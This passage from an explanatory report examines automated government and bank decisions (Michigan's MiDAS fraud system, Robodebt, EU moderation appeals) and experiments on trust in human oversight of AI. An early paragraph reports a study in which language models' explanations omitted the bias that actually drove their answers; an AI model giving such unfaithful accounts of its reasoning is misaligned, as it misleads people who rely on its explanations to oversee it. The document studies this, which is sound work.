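Loan officers may explain their decisions more reliably than the experiment's participants, who chose between two faces, because loan decisions have consequences and leave a file of evidence. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence of what caused a decision.

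The reason a person gives for a decision can be useful even if it isn't the real cause. If an officer writes that the carpenter's income is unstable, the carpenter can answer with the unpaid invoice, and an appeals officer can judge whether the stated reason justifies the refusal. But if the officer's dislike of her accent influenced the decision, the written reason would not reveal it. A bank can test a model for that sort of influence by changing one input and running it again, but it can't have an officer decide the same case again with no memory of it.

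This advantage comes from testing the model, so it doesn't extend to a language model's explanations of itself. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

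### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which used fixed rules to identify suspected benefit fraud. A court document from *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, available on Justia, describes the process. The software flagged a claim, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided whether there was fraud, issued a notice and began collecting money. A human could perform any of these steps except generating the questionnaire.

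One fault was that the system estimated income by averaging wages over a three-month quarter, although people may work for only part of one. A woman who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If she truthfully reported no income after losing her job, her report would not match MiDAS's estimate. If she then did not answer the questionnaire within ten days, the system would classify her case as fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* adds that a fault in importing data left the system without some of the information it needed.

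Claimants who sued said that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used and gave no factual basis for its findings. They also said that many people learned of a finding only after the 30-day appeal period ended. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out these allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* in 2018, before the parties had gathered evidence.

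That evidence later weakened the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. According to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* on FindLaw, the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices, and had allowed 30 days to protest before the finding became final. The judges held that two supervisors were immune from the claims, but did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

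The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

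Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed as those that did not. Investigators may have prevented many false accusations, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so they may have received cases with stronger evidence. The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it doesn't show how many people the investigators cleared.

Human investigators could not make up for a bad rule in Michigan's unemployment insurance fraud cases. About halfway through its review of the cases handled partly by people, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5% of them. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Averaging therefore accounted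 for about 34 of the 47.5 percentage points. A better rule could have avoided those fraud findings without extra human checks.

In another 15% of the reversals, staff contacted the claimant and got new information, which an investigator could have done before accusing anyone of fraud.

Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A mismatch in wage records can reveal an overpayment without showing whether someone lied or misunderstood a form. Some reversals might also have cleared people who had committed fraud, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures.

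The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people until January 2024. By then, some of them had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. When plaintiffs began to challenge the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them.

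### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and sought to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme averaged annual income figures from the tax office over the year, although benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half, when she had no work. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have been overpaid.

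The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and inconsistent with social security law. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion, and in June 2026 a court approved a settlement adding A$475 million in compensation.

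The scheme also removed people who might have noticed the mistakes. Carney describes it as little more than an existing data-matching process from which the government had removed human investigation. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that, during one phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people. People accused of owing money had to prove that they had reported their income correctly. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm".

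The bad rule and the missing checks were separate faults. An officer required to use averaged income would have approved the same false debts, but one who could obtain payslips might have found the student's real fortnightly earnings. A fully automated system that used those earnings could also have avoided her false debt. The Robodebt totals don't compare automated debts with ones a person properly checked, so they can't show how much harm each fault caused.

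Appeals corrected some individual debts but left the rule in place. Carney says that some people had won at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal by February 2017, yet the scheme continued until November 2019. Those wins did not help others whose debts came from the same calculation, because the department did not appeal against its defeats and the tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at that level. The scheme ended only after a challenge in the Federal Court.

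A document clearly stating that the agency had divided a person's annual income by 26 might have exposed the fault sooner, because anyone who had worked for only half the year could see why this was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when and how they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. Carney argues that individuals now have adequate ways to challenge a decision, but that the workings of a future scheme could still be secret.

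### Complaints about content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act allows an online platform to remove a post without human involvement, but the platform must give the user specific reasons and disclose any use of automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision.

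This arrangement resembles deferral, except that the affected person chooses which cases a human sees. It can catch errors that the AI made with high confidence, which ordinary deferral wouldn't send to a human. However, the DSA doesn't specify how closely staff must examine each complaint, so a platform could give them too little time to do more than confirm the AI's answer.

The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' complaint systems since 2024. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. Users can also go to independent dispute settlement bodies, whose decisions are not binding. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

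These figures show that complaints often change the outcome. They combine decisions that an AI made alone with decisions that involved people, so they don't show which kind was wrong more often.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate covers only the decisions that people challenge. If *e* is the share of all decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *c* the share of correct decisions that they appeal, then

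reversal rate = *ew* / [*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*]

This assumes that appeals always reach the right answer. Even then, platforms with very different error rates can have the same reversal rate:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrong decisions that users appeal | 6,000 (30%) | 6,000 (3%) |
| Correct decisions that users appeal | 14,000 (1.4%) | 14,000 (1.8%) |
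| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate | 2% | 20% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but its users are much less likely to appeal. They may not have received a clear notice, or they may expect an appeal to fail.

Real appeals complicate the comparison further. New evidence from the user may lead a reviewer to reverse a decision that was reasonable when the AI made it. The reviewer may also apply a different standard or make a mistake.

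Reports on MiDAS show how easily people confuse the error rate among appealed cases with the error rate of the whole system. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a 92% error rate for the system because only 8% of appeals confirmed fraud. But the agency later counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total. Its review reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

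Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) attributes the widely quoted figure of 93% to an early review of some of the cases. The court's 2018 opinion refers to 22,427 computer-made findings. The final review covered nearly twice as many such findings and reversed 85% of them.

An organisation can estimate its error rate by rechecking a random sample that includes cases nobody appealed. It should also record whether each reversal came from a bad rule, wrong data or new evidence. If a rule was at fault, the organisation can find everyone else it applied the rule to and correct their decisions without waiting for them to appeal.

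## Whether human involvement makes people trust AI, and whether it should

The carpenter who was refused a loan rarely learns how often the bank's decisions are wrong. She may judge the bank by whether a person was involved, which gives the bank a reason to advertise human review. In some experiments, people were more willing to use an AI or accept its decisions when a human was involved, and in others they were less willing. Neither result shows whether human involvement improved the decisions.

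### What trust is and how researchers measure it

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) uses a common definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it does its job.

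A loan officer who distrusts a credit model may still rely on it because overriding it takes time. She may also keep trusting a model after it begins to fail, as many doctors did with the AI in the heart-sound experiment.

Researchers also study different groups of people, who have different evidence to go on:

| Group | What they usually see | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, such as the loan officer | Many outputs, sometimes with the results | Does she think the model is reliable? | Does she accept its outputs, including the wrong ones? |
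| People subject to decisions, such as the carpenter | One decision about themselves | Does she think the refusal was fair? | Does she accept it, appeal or try another bank? |
| The public | A description of the system | Do they think its decisions are legitimate? | Do they use the service or vote for its supporters? |

Legitimacy differs somewhat from trust. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) describes legitimate decisions as ones that fit people's values and that people willingly obey. The carpenter could accept the bank's right to refuse her while doubting that its model is accurate.

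### Why a person might make a difference

People may want some control over an outcome that affects them. An officer who can change a model's estimate may feel that the decision is still hers, even if she rarely does.

People also care about how an authority reaches a decision. Waldman and Martin draw on research by Tom Tyler and others, who found that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if the process seems fair and gives them a chance to be heard. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies of human decision-making in which people trusted the process more when decision-makers considered their views, but less when decision-makers asked for their views and then ignored them. An appeals officer who listens to the carpenter but cannot change the result might therefore reduce her trust.

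Finally, people may believe that a human will catch the AI's errors. This belief is about accuracy and can be false, whereas control and a fair hearing can be worth having even if they don't change the error rate.

### A small amount of control

In earlier research, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that most people would use an algorithm if they knew nothing about its record, but that many abandoned it after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had watched it outperform a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

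In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people some control would reduce their aversion to algorithms. They asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students on a standardised mathematics test, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that had the same information about each student. The researchers told them that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

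Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
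| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Changing a forecast by two percentiles could reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles by at most about a ninth, so the hope of correcting the model's mistakes is unlikely to explain why so many more people chose it. They seem to have wanted some control, without caring much about the amount.

This preference also applied to forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment, being able to adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share of participants who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

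These results measure how much operators rely on AI. A customer who learns that an officer can adjust her credit score gains no control herself, so she may react differently.

### Decisions with and without an overseer

Waldman and Martin studied how members of the public judge government decisions. Each participant read 30 short descriptions of decisions, which differed in type, data source, error rate and form of oversight. In one, a computer program assessed patients' need for services under Medicare or Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. The program wrongly denied care in 10% of cases, and the organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision.

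Participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. One group of 294 people rated decisions by computer programs, and another of 305 rated similar decisions by people.

| Who decided | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| A program, with a human overseer | 8.9 |
| A program, with notice to citizens that it made the decision | −3.9 |
| People | −8.7 |
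| A program, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.4 |

Programs with a human overseer were the only arrangement with a positive average legitimacy score, and they scored higher than people deciding without a program. After accounting for the other details, Waldman and Martin found that an overseer added 11 points compared with notice alone. Each ten-percentage-point increase in a program's error rate reduced its legitimacy by about 11 points. Adding an overseer therefore raised legitimacy about as much as cutting the error rate from 20% to 10%, although the descriptions did not say that the overseer prevented errors.

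Participants may have assumed that the overseer would correct the errors mentioned in the description. They weren't told how much time or authority the overseer had, so the experiment can't show whether they expected the overseer to catch errors or approved of the procedure itself. The gain from oversight over notice was 19 points for parole, 17 for policing and 13 for health services, but only two for pothole repair, which was not statistically significant. Either explanation fits this pattern, because people have more reason to want both accuracy and a fair process when the stakes are high.

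The low score for programs with neither notice nor oversight may partly reflect the wording. Participants read that the organisation did not notify citizens or oversee the decision, which could have sounded like an admission of negligence, so the comparison with notice is fairer. Participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks and did not represent the American public, so the differences between arrangements are more informative than the scores.

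Waldman and Martin caution that their results don't show that human oversight is the best safeguard. Public approval of oversight could even strengthen Green's criticism that it makes flawed tools seem acceptable.

The bank can't assume that other safeguards would have the same effect. In a companion experiment on decisions by companies, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) found that common measures such as notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) argues, though, that consumers are surprisingly willing to let algorithms make decisions about them, especially when this has a practical advantage. The carpenter, for example, might prefer a model's answer in one minute to an officer's in three weeks.

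### Where human involvement lowers legitimacy

The effect of adding a person also depends on who that person is. *Power in the Loop* (2026) examined China's Health Code, a system that combined an algorithm's assessment of people's COVID-19 risk with decisions by officials. Participants judged a quarantine decision in a situation where they were confident they posed no risk. Some descriptions attributed the final decision to a data model alone, and others to an algorithmic process that involved officials.

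People were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials were involved. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for trust in local and central government. Women, ethnic minorities and people with rural household registration were more likely to see full automation as more legitimate. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement.

The paper suggests that disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while party members expected to benefit from officials' discretion. Such expectations can be reasonable. In the American bail cases that Albright studied, judges' discretion widened the racial gap already present in the algorithm's recommendations.

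The study covered only decisions that people believed were wrong, which may also help explain the result. A mistaken quarantine order might seem worse if an official could have stopped it. Waldman and Martin's participants likewise judged human errors more harshly. An increase of ten percentage points in the error rate lowered the legitimacy of human decisions by about 15 points, compared with 11 for programs. A study of correct decisions in China might therefore have found a smaller difference, or none.

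### When giving feedback lowers trust

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that asking people to correct an AI reduced their trust in it. We might expect the opposite if control makes people readier to use an AI.

Researchers showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and made deliberate mistakes. In half of the conditions, they asked participants to delete wrong boxes and add missing ones, and told them the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. In the other conditions, participants only marked each result as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers.

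The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. All participants saw 18 errors in total. After each round, they estimated the system's accuracy, and at the end they rated how much they agreed with three statements, including that the system performed reliably.

Participants who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of accuracy and trusted the system less. The researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the system had improved. The effects were modest: feedback accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in the error of participants' accuracy estimates.

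Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting the system's mistakes made those mistakes more memorable. Participants could move quickly past an image the system got right but had to work on one it got wrong. They may also have resented the extra effort.

The people who drew boxes in the experiment also believed that the system was learning from them, so the effects of drawing and of that belief could not be distinguished. In 2026, the same researchers separated these factors. They kept the original data from two conditions and recruited new participants for two more. In one new condition, people drew boxes without expecting the system to learn. In the other, they expected it to learn from simple right-or-wrong answers. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

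They then ran two experiments with a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. It displayed the five words that had most influenced its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's decision, and others also chose a better list of words. Again the program only appeared to learn from the feedback. The last experiment varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had affected the results.

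| | Faces in images | Textbook passages, fixed order | Textbook passages, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 students |
| True accuracy in every round | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Effect of the type of feedback on stated trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of the type of feedback on estimated accuracy | Not significant, but close | Not significant | Not significant |
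| Change in estimated accuracy between the first and last rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |

In the experiment with faces, the only significant effect of drawing boxes was that participants thought the system had changed more for the worse. Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. That was the finding in 2020, but it was not significant in the expanded experiment, even though that experiment reused part of the earlier data.

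Honeycutt and colleagues argue that the effect on trust depends on how subjective the task is. It is easy to see whether a box contains a face, so correcting the system draws attention to an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history book, so changing the system's list may feel more like teaching it to share their judgment.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The tasks also differed in the number of items, the effort required and whether participants saw an explanation. Some participants in the textbook experiments corrected only the system's choice of subject, which had an objectively right answer. If objective corrections reduce trust, these participants should have trusted the system less than those who gave no feedback, but there was no significant difference. Correcting a subject takes much less work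 than drawing a box, so effort might explain the results better than subjectivity. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly, and call for experiments that do.

Dietvorst and colleagues may also have found a benefit because their participants had a different kind of control. They could immediately change a forecast that affected their own pay, without seeing the right answer, whereas the people who corrected boxes were fixing obvious errors to improve later results. The studies also used different measures, and someone can choose to use an adjustable system without rating it as reliable.

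### More confidence without more accuracy

Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment shows that giving people control over a system can improve their opinion of it without improving its results. The researchers randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to ten percentiles, or adjust them freely.

After the first round of ten forecasts, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who had to use them unchanged. By the end of the experiment, they also had more confidence in the model relative to their own forecasting. But in that first round, limited adjustments made the forecasts no more accurate than the model alone, and free adjustments made them significantly less accurate.

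Participants then chose how to make ten more forecasts:

| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| The model's forecasts unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Their own forecasts | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant. People chose their own methods in this round, so differences between the people could also have affected the results.

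Allowing small adjustments can still reduce errors if people would otherwise reject the model. In the second experiment, 47% of participants chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 71% did when they could adjust them by up to ten percentiles. If the errors in the table applied to those choices, the average error would fall from about 21.5 percentiles to 19.8. Using the unadjusted forecasts for everyone would reduce it further, to 18.2. Adjustment helps here because it persuades people to use the model, so a bank that already runs its model alone would gain nothing from it.

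The participants' greater confidence in the model was reasonable, because it forecast better than they did. But people learn little about a model's quality from being able to adjust its forecasts. An organisation might win acceptance for a poor model by letting people make such adjustments, although the experiment did not test this.

### What calibrated trust requires

People can't calibrate their trust in a system by impressions alone, because impressions are an uncertain guide to its reliability. In Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 experiment, participants noticed when accuracy rose or fell by ten percentage points each round. In the later experiments, participants also perceived trends when accuracy had not changed.

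When humans review a system's outputs, people need to know how many errors the reviewers catch, how many they miss and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. Suppose two banks each assess 1,000 applications with a model that gets 100 of them wrong, and both advertise that an officer reviews every decision.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors that officers catch | 60 | 10 |
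| Model's errors that officers miss | 40 | 90 |
| Correct outputs that officers change to wrong ones | 9 | 27 |
| Errors after review | 49 | 117 |

Review roughly halves the errors at Bank A but adds 17 at Bank B. A customer who trusts both banks equally because they employ reviewers trusts Bank B too much or Bank A too little. Bank B could truthfully announce that its officers corrected ten errors, so a count of errors caught is misleading without a count of errors introduced.

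A bank can recheck random decisions or plant errors to estimate how many errors its officers miss. It should also publish how often officers err without the model, so that people can compare human review with the model alone and with officers alone. An independent auditor would need to check the figures, because the bank benefits from favourable ones, and the bank would have to update them when it changed the model or the officers' workload.

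Publishing these rates would not guarantee that people use them. Waldman and Martin's participants did lower their ratings as the stated error rate rose. But Dietvorst and colleagues told everyone the model's average error, and most people in the first experiment still rejected the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. They didn't know how large their own errors would be, so they couldn't compare the two. But in earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, some people avoided the algorithm even after recognising that it was more accurate.

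An overall rate may also be too broad for a particular decision. If Bank A's officers catch 70% of the errors on salaried applicants but only 20% of those on self-employed ones, its overall rate of 60% would give the carpenter too much confidence. She and the officer reviewing her file both need the rate for self-employed applicants.
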